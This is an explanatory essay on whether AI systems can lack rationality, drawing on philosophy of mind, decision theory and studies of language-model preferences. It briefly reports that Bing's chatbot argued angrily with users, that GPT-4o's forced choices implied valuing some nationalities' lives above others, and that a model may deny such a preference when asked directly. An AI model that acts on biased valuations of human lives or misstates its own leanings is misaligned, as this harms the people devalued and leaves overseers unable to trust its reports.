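# Can an AI system lack all rationality, and does that matter for safety?

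## What does it mean for a system to have no rationality?

Rationality is responsiveness to reasons. A person believes rationally when the evidence supports the belief, and acts rationally when the action makes sense given what the person wants and knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took the idea from philosophy and economics, and many of them describe their field as building machines that act rationally. The idea also matters for AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls the pursuit of goals a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. A machine that printed random characters would pursue no goals. Whether an AI system could be entirely like that, and whether people could then stop worrying about it, depends a good deal on what "no rationality"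 means.

### Irrational and arational

Philosophers distinguish the rationality of beliefs from the rationality of actions. Beliefs are often irrational because they conflict with each other. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. These three beliefs cannot all be true, although any two of them could be.

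The most relevant kind of rationality for actions here is instrumental rationality, which means choosing actions that tend to serve one's goals, given the information one has. Way gives the example, in *Instrumental Rationality*, of a smoker who decides to quit. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps toward quitting.

The clause about information matters because an intention can be instrumentally rational even when it rests on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she thinks contains gin, though it contains petrol. Her intention to mix and drink it fits her desire and her belief, even if, on some theories, she has no reason to drink what is in the bottle. The same entry describes a madman who wants to start a nuclear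 war and knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his goal just as well. Instrumental rationality concerns the fit between means and ends, so a system can be instrumentally rational and still have bad goals.

A person is instrumentally incoherent when she intends an end, believes that she will reach it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. A stone cannot be incoherent in this way because it has no intentions or beliefs that could conflict. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", meaning that only a creature that is rational to begin with can be irrational. Things that lack reason altogether, such as stones and dice, are arational, and it makes no sense to ask whether they had good grounds for what they did.

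In everyday speech, "irrational" can mean either reasoning badly or having no rationality at all, which makes the two easy to confuse. If Davidson is right, a system with no rationality at all is arational rather than irrational. An AI system that contradicts itself, or takes a foolish route to a sensible goal, is therefore not an example of a system without rationality, because its mistakes count as mistakes only against a background of things it gets right.

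All this assumes that we can tell whether a machine has beliefs and intentions, which philosophers dispute. One influential proposal, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, makes the answer depend on whether treating the machine as a rational agent helps to predict its behaviour. Computer scientists have mostly avoided the dispute by describing only behaviour.

### Policies and utility functions

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. An observer could in principle record all of an agent's behaviour in a table that lists every possible history of inputs and the action that follows. If the agent randomises, the observer has to try each row several times and record how often each action comes up. Such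 a table is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input a system can receive. The simplest example is the uniformly random policy, which gives every available action the same probability whatever the input.

A policy describes what a system does, but not how well it does it. Judging that requires a standard of success, which Russell and Norvig have outside observers supply. A common standard is a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents a goal. Since a system can rarely be sure what its action will lead to, actions are usually judged by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that takes the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in. A rational action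 can therefore turn out badly. In their example, a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend acts rationally, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him.

A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot vacuums its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If the robot knows the layout, clean squares stay clean, and each clean square earns one point at each moment, no policy does better. If the standard also deducts a point for every move, the same robot does poorly, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

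A claim that a system has no rationality must specify a goal or a range of goals. If it means only that the system's behaviour fails to serve the designer's goal, then plenty of ordinary faulty software has no rationality. A much stronger and more interesting claim is that the behaviour serves no goal anyone could reasonably ascribe to the system. Looking for a goal written down inside the machine will not settle this either way. For example, the vacuum robot follows a rule of three or four lines that contains no utility function, yet it is rational by the textbook's definition.

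### Randomness is something else

People often picture a system without rationality as a random one. The two properties come apart in both directions.

A stopped clock is perfectly predictable because it always shows the same time. It serves no goal of its own, and it serves its owner's only by coincidence, twice a day. Even a working clock is a poor candidate for a rational being. Russell and Norvig call clocks "a kind of degenerate agent" because nothing that happens outside a clock affects what it does. They grant that a working clock acts rationally, given that it can perceive nothing. But they write that if the maker foresaw the owner's trip to Australia and built in a mechanism to turn the hands back at the right moment, the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker.

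A good poker player, by contrast, is unpredictable on purpose. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a version of the game small enough to check by hand. Two players each stake one unit and draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. They take turns to pass or bet one more unit. A player who passes after a bet loses the stake, and otherwise the higher card wins. Kuhn found that the second player has a single optimal way to play. If the opponent passes, she should always bet with the 3, never with the 2, and one third of the time with the 1, which is a pure bluff.

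The second player bluffs one time in three because that rate leaves the first player no better off calling than giving up. Suppose the first player holds the 2, passes, and then faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to hold the 3 or the 1. She always bets with the 3 and bets one time in three with the 1, so three out of four such bets come from the 3. Calling loses two units three times in four and wins two units the fourth time, for an average loss of one unit. Giving up also loses one unit. If she bluffed more often, the first player would do better to call every time, and if she never bluffed, to give up every time. Playing this way, she wins at least an eighteenth of a unit per round on average.

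Chance can help an agent even when it has no opponent. Without its location sensor, the vacuum robot can detect dirt but cannot tell which square it is on. If its rule on a clean square is "go left" and it starts on the left, it will push against the wall forever. If it flips a coin to choose its direction instead, it reaches the other square in two steps on average. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* treats this as a useful trick for a badly equipped machine. Randomising is usually not rational for an agent acting alone, and a robot that kept track of where it had been would do better.

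The poker player's policy differs from a die roll because her odds of betting depend on her card in a way that wins money. A uniformly random player would bet half the time on every card.

### Five movers and a piece of cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use a miniature world in which such differences are easy to see. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then steps left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We can replace the mouse with any device that can register the cheese and move, and consider five policies it might follow.

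| Mover | Chance of stepping left, cheese on the left | Chance of stepping left, cheese on the right | How often it gets the cheese | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Left-goer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% seeker | 80% | 20% | 80% | +0.6 |
| Perfect seeker | 100% | 0% | 100% | +1 |
| Avoider | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 |

The coin-flipper follows the uniformly random policy. The position of the cheese does not affect the coin-flipper's steps, and knowing that somebody wanted the cheese would not help predict them.

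Like a stopped clock, the left-goer is completely predictable, but the cheese influences it no more than it influences the coin-flipper. The two collect cheese equally often, so counting successes alone would not distinguish them. The table's two middle columns show how they differ, and also what they have in common, which is that each has the same number in both columns. Judged against a different goal, such as ending up on the left, the left-goer would succeed every time.

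The two numbers differ for the 80% seeker. It errs one time in five, and a strict enough judge might call it irrational for that, but it is clearly not arational with respect to cheese. MacDermott and colleagues designed their measure to cover every level of competence, to avoid assuming that only optimal agents pursue goals. Imperfect seekers take longer to identify. In a run of ten steps, a coin-flipper will get the cheese eight or more times about once in eighteen runs, so someone who watches only a short run can mistake luck for purpose.

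If the goal is cheese, the perfect seeker meets Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent. It doesn't need to deliberate, because a wire from a cheese detector to its wheels would be enough.

The avoider has the worst score in the table and is as far from randomness as the perfect seeker. A mover choosing at random would miss the cheese only half the time, so one that misses it every time must be making full use of where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues treat a policy that does as badly as possible by some utility function as just as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible, because neither is likely to happen by accident. They concede that one could instead give the avoider a negative score. If the utilities were reversed, as they would be if the cheese were poisoned, the avoider would be the rational mover, so a system that constantly fails at the task people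 set for it may be succeeding at another.

For all five, the mover's steps must be able to affect whether the cheese arrives. Otherwise, no pattern in those steps could count as pursuit of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure, a system is never goal-directed toward something it cannot affect.

### What counts as an AI system

Whether an AI system can lack all rationality depends partly on how AI is defined. The section *What Is AI?*, from a more recent edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, classifies definitions by whether their standard is human performance or rationality, and whether they apply it to thought or behaviour. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, belongs with human behaviour. The attempt to program the laws of logic belongs with rational thought. Rational behaviour has been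 the prevailing approach for most of the field's history. It defines AI as "the study and construction of agents that do the right thing", where the right thing depends on the objective that people give the agent.

If an AI system is by definition one that acts rationally, then an AI system with no rationality is a contradiction in terms. But this only restricts what we can call an AI system, and somebody could still build the same machine under another name. The definition also admits degrees, since the textbook accepts that perfect rationality is out of reach in complex environments and allows for limited rationality. It even covers very simple systems, such as a pocket calculator, which can be described as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2". The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* allows this description, but notes that it hardly helps anyone understand a calculator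 and warns against using the notion of an agent to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

The other common way to define AI is by how people build it. Many people now use "AI" more or less as a synonym for machine learning, the family of methods by which programs improve with experience. *What Is AI?* points out that machine learning is only a subfield and that some AI systems do without it. A definition by method therefore has to include other methods too, and lawmakers regulating AI have had to write their own definitions. Any list of methods today would include neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers typically start most of the weights at random values, and training then gradually shifts them toward values that produce better results.

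An untrained network has all the parts it will have after training, but nothing has yet tied its outputs to a goal. If AI systems are defined by method, it is an AI system, and a nearly ideal example of one without rationality.

An untrained network's weights are drawn at random, but after that the same input always yields the same output, unless the engineers add a random step at the end. If such a network controls the mover, with a fixed rule for reading off left or right, it must do one of four things: always go left, always go right, always go toward the cheese, or always go away from it. It could therefore be a perfect cheese seeker by luck. This is a real possibility in the cheese world, but the chance soon becomes negligible in larger worlds, since one with twenty situations and two actions in each allows over a million such fixed rules. Judged by behaviour alone, the lucky network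 is rational with respect to cheese. A philosopher who holds that rationality means acting because of reasons, and not just in line with them, would reply that it has no rationality.

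## Can something with no rationality have beliefs or goals?

A network that reaches the cheese by luck behaves as if it wanted cheese, but it may not actually want anything. Many philosophers of mind have argued that beliefs and goals require some rationality, so a system with no rationality would have no beliefs or goals. On their view, nobody can establish that a machine has beliefs without also establishing that it is at least partly rational. They disagree about how much rationality a mind needs and why it needs any.

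### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way, which he calls the design stance, is to work out from the program what the computer will do. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. People take the same stance when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin, without knowing what the bell is made of. The physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. In principle it would work for chess, but nobody could trace the energy through a whole computer to find its next move. It is mostly useful for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will not reply.

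By 1971, Dennett writes, the best chess computers had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to work out which move was most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the computer had about the position. This is the intentional stance, the riskiest of Dennett's three stances. It fails if the machine breaks down, the program is weak, or the opponent is not good enough to find the best move. Dennett thought it worked often enough to be useful and was the only stance that worked for the best programs.

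The same person can take the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. In 1971 Dennett thought it beside the point whether the computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whether we speak of its beliefs or its store of information. He also held that the intentional stance works whether or not the machine is deterministic. A chess program that picks at random between two equally good moves still has goals by this test.

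### Beliefs that lead nowhere

Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at another. Everyone expects it to go for the cheese. We take the mouse to believe that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. But we can't predict what it will do from these two beliefs unless we also assume that it puts them together and acts on the conclusion. Otherwise it might walk up to the cat, stand still or do anything else. Dennett concludes that unless we assume a creature believes what follows from its beliefs, we can never rule out its doing something utterly stupid, so ascribing beliefs to it gives us no predictive power.

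We also have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree might believe it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe the sun is out and want shade, so we can't infer his belief from his behavior without assuming a desire. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett avoids this circle by presuming that people mostly believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances.

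So far, this argument is only about when it is useful to ascribe beliefs. A critic could accept all of it and still hold that a wholly irrational creature has beliefs that nobody can detect. To rule that out, Dennett must also claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett (1981) claims in *True Believers* that anything for which the intentional stance gives many reliable predictions of behaviour is a believer in the fullest sense. He recognises that this might make everything a believer. For example, if we assume that the lectern in a lecture hall is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move.

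Dennett disqualifies the lectern because ascribing a belief and a desire to it gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. We already knew that it would stay put, and chose the belief and desire to fit. Similarly, saying that the left-goer in the cheese world wants to be on the left adds nothing to the observation that it always goes left.

This answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who knew all of physics would not need to talk about what people believe, just as an engineer does not need to talk about what a thermostat believes. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond in much the same way. The Martians could predict every movement without seeing what the movements had in common. People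 can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that how well it would work is an objective fact. Others hold that a system's goals depend on the observer's model of it.

The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern because it responds to its surroundings. Dennett half-seriously grants it about six beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the device has no concept of heat. With different equipment attached, the same mechanism would control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

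Dennett then imagines improving the device by giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device suits fewer jobs other than heating rooms, and its internal states enter into more inferences. Eventually Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, though he names no point at which this happens. What the device believes becomes more definite as the inferences multiply, so a state that led to no inferences would hardly be a belief about anything.

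Some philosophers set a stricter requirement for having beliefs or goals. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would attribute beliefs and wants only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks this would exclude thermostats. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, requires that an agent's perceptions not lead to one fixed response. An agent can try one means to an end, fail, and try another. A plain thermostat does not do this, but one that could switch fuel dealers when the first ran out might.

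### Charity

Davidson reached a similar conclusion by asking how an interpreter with no dictionary could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* traces this project, called radical interpretation, to his teacher W. V. O. Quine. Suppose the speaker says the same words whenever it starts to rain. They probably mean that it is raining, but only if she believes it is when she says them. But to find out what she believes, the interpreter needs to know what her words mean.

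The principle of charity tells an interpreter to assume from the start that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. If a translation has her claiming that rain is dry, the translation is more likely to be wrong than her beliefs. *Problems of Rationality*, a review of Davidson's essays, quotes his view that common ground is a condition of understanding. He applied the principle to desires and values as well as to factual beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also denied that there is any underlying mental reality to study apart from interpretation. On that view, any belief must be one that some interpreter could make sense of.

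The principle of charity explains why Davidson thought that only a largely rational creature could be irrational. We can understand the smoker who means to quit but still buys cigarettes because so much else about her makes sense. She knows what cigarettes are, where to buy them and why she wanted to stop. If we took away enough of these sensible beliefs and desires, we would see only a body moving about in a shop, and we would have no grounds for calling it irrational or even for saying that it was buying anything.

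Davidson sets a much stricter condition for thought than Dennett does. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports his claim that only creatures that communicate with others can think. Dennett's mouse would therefore have no thoughts, even if it avoided the cat sensibly.

It is less clear how much consistency Davidson demanded. He wrote of "a large degree", but Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, suspects that Davidson meant perfect consistency. Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences.

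### How little is enough?

Cherniak objects to making ideal rationality a requirement for belief because nobody has unlimited time and memory. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Many people have wanted to know whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic and failed to find out, but nobody concludes that they don't believe the axioms.

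Even checking beliefs for contradictions soon becomes impossible. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, doubles in length with each independent belief. In a later book, Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that it could not check 138 beliefs in twenty billion years.

The other extreme is what Cherniak calls the assent theory, on which an agent believes whatever it would affirm. The theory requires no rationality, so we can't use the beliefs it attributes to an agent to predict anything the agent will do except affirm things. On this theory, a machine that printed "yes" after every statement would believe every statement, including ones that contradict each other.

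Cherniak's own condition lies in between. An agent with certain beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. It must also make some of the useful inferences. For example, a woman living below a dam supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she would never conclude that the dam will break, even to save her life, she cannot act on these beliefs. Cherniak denies that someone who generally reasoned like this would have any beliefs. He also denies beliefs to someone whose reasoning is valid but useless, such as someone who only ever deduces "*p* and *p*" from *p*, then "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on.

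Taken literally, "some" is too weak a requirement, because a creature that behaves at random will, given enough time, do some of the things appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires. The coin-flipper in the cheese world would count equally as wanting cheese and as wanting to avoid it. Cherniak saw this problem and also required "negative rationality", which means that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions.

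Cherniak gives no number for "too many". Chance is one natural standard, since he objects that belief without rationality would leave every action equally probable. The 80% seeker easily beats that standard. A mover that reached the cheese 51% of the time would beat it too, although telling it apart from a coin-flipper would take about ten thousand steps. It seems a stretch to say that such a mover wants cheese. Cherniak could agree, because he presents his conditions as necessary for having beliefs and leaves open whether they are sufficient.

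Dennett had already objected to fixing any permitted level of error. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves is legal. If some weak players' games contain three unnoticed illegal moves on average, they are still playing chess and breaking its rules, not a different game in which *k* is three.

Cherniak answers that psychology can be used to set the minimum level of rationality without making it arbitrary. People find some inferences easier than others, and they do not have all their beliefs in mind at once. A man who is thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger his landlord and that he is playing it should conclude that he will anger his landlord. If he has not yet put the two thoughts together, his failure to draw that conclusion counts less against him.

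Cherniak's condition works fairly well for people because we know roughly what people find easy. Different things might be easy for a machine, and an observer who didn't know what they were couldn't tell an excusable lapse from a sign that the machine had no beliefs. The condition clearly rules out a system that never does better than chance, but applying it to a machine that does better requires some knowledge of how the machine works.

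### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stephen Stich thinks ideal rationality is the wrong standard. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Dennett had claimed that when someone acts unexpectedly, we first suspect missing information or an unexpected desire. Stich instead assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Psychologists who study reasoning errors make similar assumptions, and Stich argues that their work would be incoherent if only ideally rational creatures had beliefs.

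He agrees that some failures make us doubt that a person has the beliefs in question. In one of his examples, a factory worker named Otto has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. Otto says he saw it, remembered the rule and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would look for a hidden motive before believing this. Oscar, a safety engineer, also fails to draw a conclusion from what he knows, and there is an explosion. But seeing the danger required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later.

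For Stich, the difference is that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. On his account, to say that someone believes *p* is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert *p* sincerely. The two states are similar partly because they lead to similar inferences. We can describe the beliefs of someone who makes familiar mistakes, since we make them too, but when the mistakes are very unfamiliar we no longer know how to describe what the person believes.

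Stich quotes two replies from Dennett. In the first, Dennett argued that all the evidence for ascribing one of two contradictory beliefs is also the best evidence against ascribing the other. He conceded more about everyday mistakes. He granted that we learn from experience which mistakes people tend to make and use this to predict them, but insisted that we add these lessons to a framework that is still about what a rational agent would do. Similarly, he writes in *True Believers* that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward. When someone deceives herself, he suggests, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs she has.

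Stich prefers this softer position but thinks that nobody can state the standard it starts from. For example, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past or only that there is food over there. Stich's own account fits the lemonade stand better than Dennett's does, but it has trouble with minds very unlike ours. If a flawless reasoner had patterns of thought nothing like ours, Dennett could still treat it as an ideal believer, while Stich would struggle to say what it believed.

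### Language models

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a new test case because they answer questions fluently but also make odd mistakes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that these models have internal representations that meet the conditions set by the main philosophical theories of representation. But beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive. They leave open whether a model does what its supposed beliefs and desires make appropriate, which is close to Cherniak's question. A model that affirms a statement when asked satisfies only the assent theory.

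Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that a model answered a question, and argue that answering suggests knowledge and that knowledge suggests belief. Critics point out that models invent facts and make errors in planning and reasoning. Cappelen and Dever reply that people fail in similar ways.

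That is a good reply to anyone who demands ideal rationality, but a weaker one to Stich or Cherniak, who think the kind of mistake matters. A slip in a long multiplication is like the boy's wrong change. A model that wrote out a rule, wrote that the rule applied, and then didn't follow it would be more like Otto. One such lapse wouldn't settle whether the model believed the rule, since Cherniak grants that people sometimes miss even the most obvious inferences. But if the model did this constantly, it would be hard to say that it believed the rule.

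### A machine that answers at random

Suppose a program responds to every question by printing three characters, each drawn with equal probability from the 26 letters and a space. Whatever the question, it will print "yes" about once in twenty thousand times, and "no" followed by a space just as often. Now suppose somebody asks whether a dam is about to break, and the program prints "yes".

On Dennett's view, the program has no beliefs about the dam. Anyone who knows the design can already give the probability of every output, and attributing beliefs or desires to the program would not improve those predictions. The desire invented for the lectern at least predicted its behavior, but a desire invented to explain this "yes" would fail to predict the next answer. Davidson would find nothing to interpret, because no translation could make the outputs mostly true or consistent. The program never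 made a claim, so it has not made a mistake if the dam is sound. Cherniak's condition also excludes the program, but only because of the added requirement of negative rationality.

Stich takes beliefs to be internal states. This program has no internal state that leads to inferences about dams, so on his account it believes nothing either. But suppose a system reasoned about dams much as an engineer does, and a faulty printer then replaced its answers with random characters. The intentional stance would not help someone who saw only the printouts. Stich could still say that the system believed the dam was about to break.

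## Are today's AI systems random output generators?

A chatbot draws its words partly by chance, like the program that prints three random characters, but the probability of each word depends on the text the chatbot receives.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at those odds, adds it to the text and starts again. If token *i* has the score *z*, its probability is

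$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and *T* is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the three powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently.

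| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the temperature falls toward zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score. As the temperature rises, each probability approaches one third, and the system approaches the uniformly random policy. Anyone who controls the temperature can therefore make a very capable model print nonsense by raising it enough. The network would still compute the same scores for the same text, much as the system with the faulty printer went on reasoning about dams.

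At ordinary settings, a language model picks each token at random from options that its scores have already narrowed. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris", so the random draw hardly matters. After "Once upon a time there was a", many tokens are plausible, and the draw matters more. Unlike the coin-flipper in the cheese world, whose odds were the same wherever the cheese was, a language model gives very different odds when "France" is changed to "Peru".

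### What training changes

An untrained language model's output is close to random. It usually gives all possible next tokens similar scores, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of coming next, whatever the preceding text. The chance that the model produces a particular ten-token sentence is about one in 10<sup>50</sup>.

The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 11.5 for the untrained network and would be zero if the network gave that token a probability of 1. The program then adjusts the weights slightly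 to reduce the penalty.

Suppose the token with score 1 came next in the three-token example. Its probability was 0.24, so training pushes its score up with a strength of 1 minus 0.24, or 0.76. Training pushes the other two scores down with strengths equal to their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. The network uses the same weights for every passage, so it can't simply store a separate correction for each one. Training favours weights that capture grammar, facts and arithmetic because these all help with prediction.

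Rewarding a model for prediction is an odd way to make it act rationally. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, an online essay from the early days of GPT-4, points out that a model that learns chess by prediction gets the same reward whether the player it imitates wins or loses. The essay concludes that any rationality such a model has is incidental and brittle, because the model might switch from imitating a rational person to imitating an angry one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently done something like this in arguments with users.

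One commenter replied that human writing often gives a result without showing the working. To predict the result, a model may need some way of working it out, which need not resemble human reasoning. The essay also allows that later stages of training could make a difference, and developers now rely heavily on one such stage, reinforcement learning. It makes outputs more likely when they succeed, so a model trained on chess this way does get a reward for winning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm.

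### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known description of language models as chance devices. The paper criticised the race to build ever larger models. It called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilistic information about how words combine, without any reference to meaning.

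Bender and colleagues claimed that language models lack understanding, which could be true even of a model whose every answer was correct. A parrot that says "hello" whenever the door opens may understand nothing, yet its "hello" is good evidence that somebody has come in. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and Bender and colleagues did write that language models stitch words together haphazardly. But they also wrote that the models use information about how words combine, which a generator of random output would not do.

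The models they had in mind included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before today's chatbots. Philosophers, including Goldstein and Levinstein and Cappelen and Dever, still disagree about whether newer models understand anything. It is much easier to test whether the output is random.

### Tea, coffee and cocoa

One test is whether preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should also prefer tea to cocoa. If she chose by tossing a coin for each of the three pairs, her choices would form a circle one time in four, because two of the eight possible results are circles.

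Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such circles in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they swapped the order of the options. The largest models' preferences went in circles less than 1% of the time.

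They also checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. Their method gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows the utility to vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A model can therefore give different answers to the same question and still have a definite ranking. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the temperature for two versions of GPT-4o, the average utilities hardly moved, with correlations above 0.99.

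This is strong evidence against random choice but weaker evidence that the models want anything, because most of the choices were answers about imaginary situations. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These were still verbal answers, but they suggest that the rankings carry over to open questions.

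### Ten American lives

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

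Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original experiment exactly. Their result still makes it hard to say that GPT-4o simply values some nationalities more. Its leanings may have been so slight that they showed only when it had to choose. Or its training may have favoured the neutral answer to questions about the worth of human lives, in which case the second scale would hide a leaning that the first had revealed. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

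They had also tested whether the rankings stayed similar when the language, wording, punctuation or option labels changed, and found high correlations in the two versions of GPT-4o. But those tests still required the models to choose one of the options.

Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models. Listing the answers in the opposite order, or asking for a number instead of the answer's full text, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey. They see this as a warning about evaluations that use only one format, but they accept that models' preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

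Despite the paper's title, little of this behavior is random in the way a die roll is. The survey experiments ran at temperature zero, so sampling could not explain the shifts, and a random answerer would have chosen "No preference" only about one time in five. The models responded consistently to features of the question that should have been irrelevant, which is a reason to call them irrational rather than arational, as those terms were used earlier.

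### Familiar mistakes

Some of the models' errors resemble human ones. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years, to find the sum at which each model would choose to wait. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more gently after that. People tend to discount the future in the same way.

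Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. Suppose it values money due in *n* months by dividing the sum by 1 + 0.1*n*. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,050 next month, because the later sum is worth only about $955 today. If both dates are a year further off, the values are about $455 and $457, so it prefers to wait. Once the year has passed, it switches to the immediate $1,000. A random chooser shows no such pattern, because it takes the delayed money half the time whatever the amount. The hyperbolic curve fitted better in larger models, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

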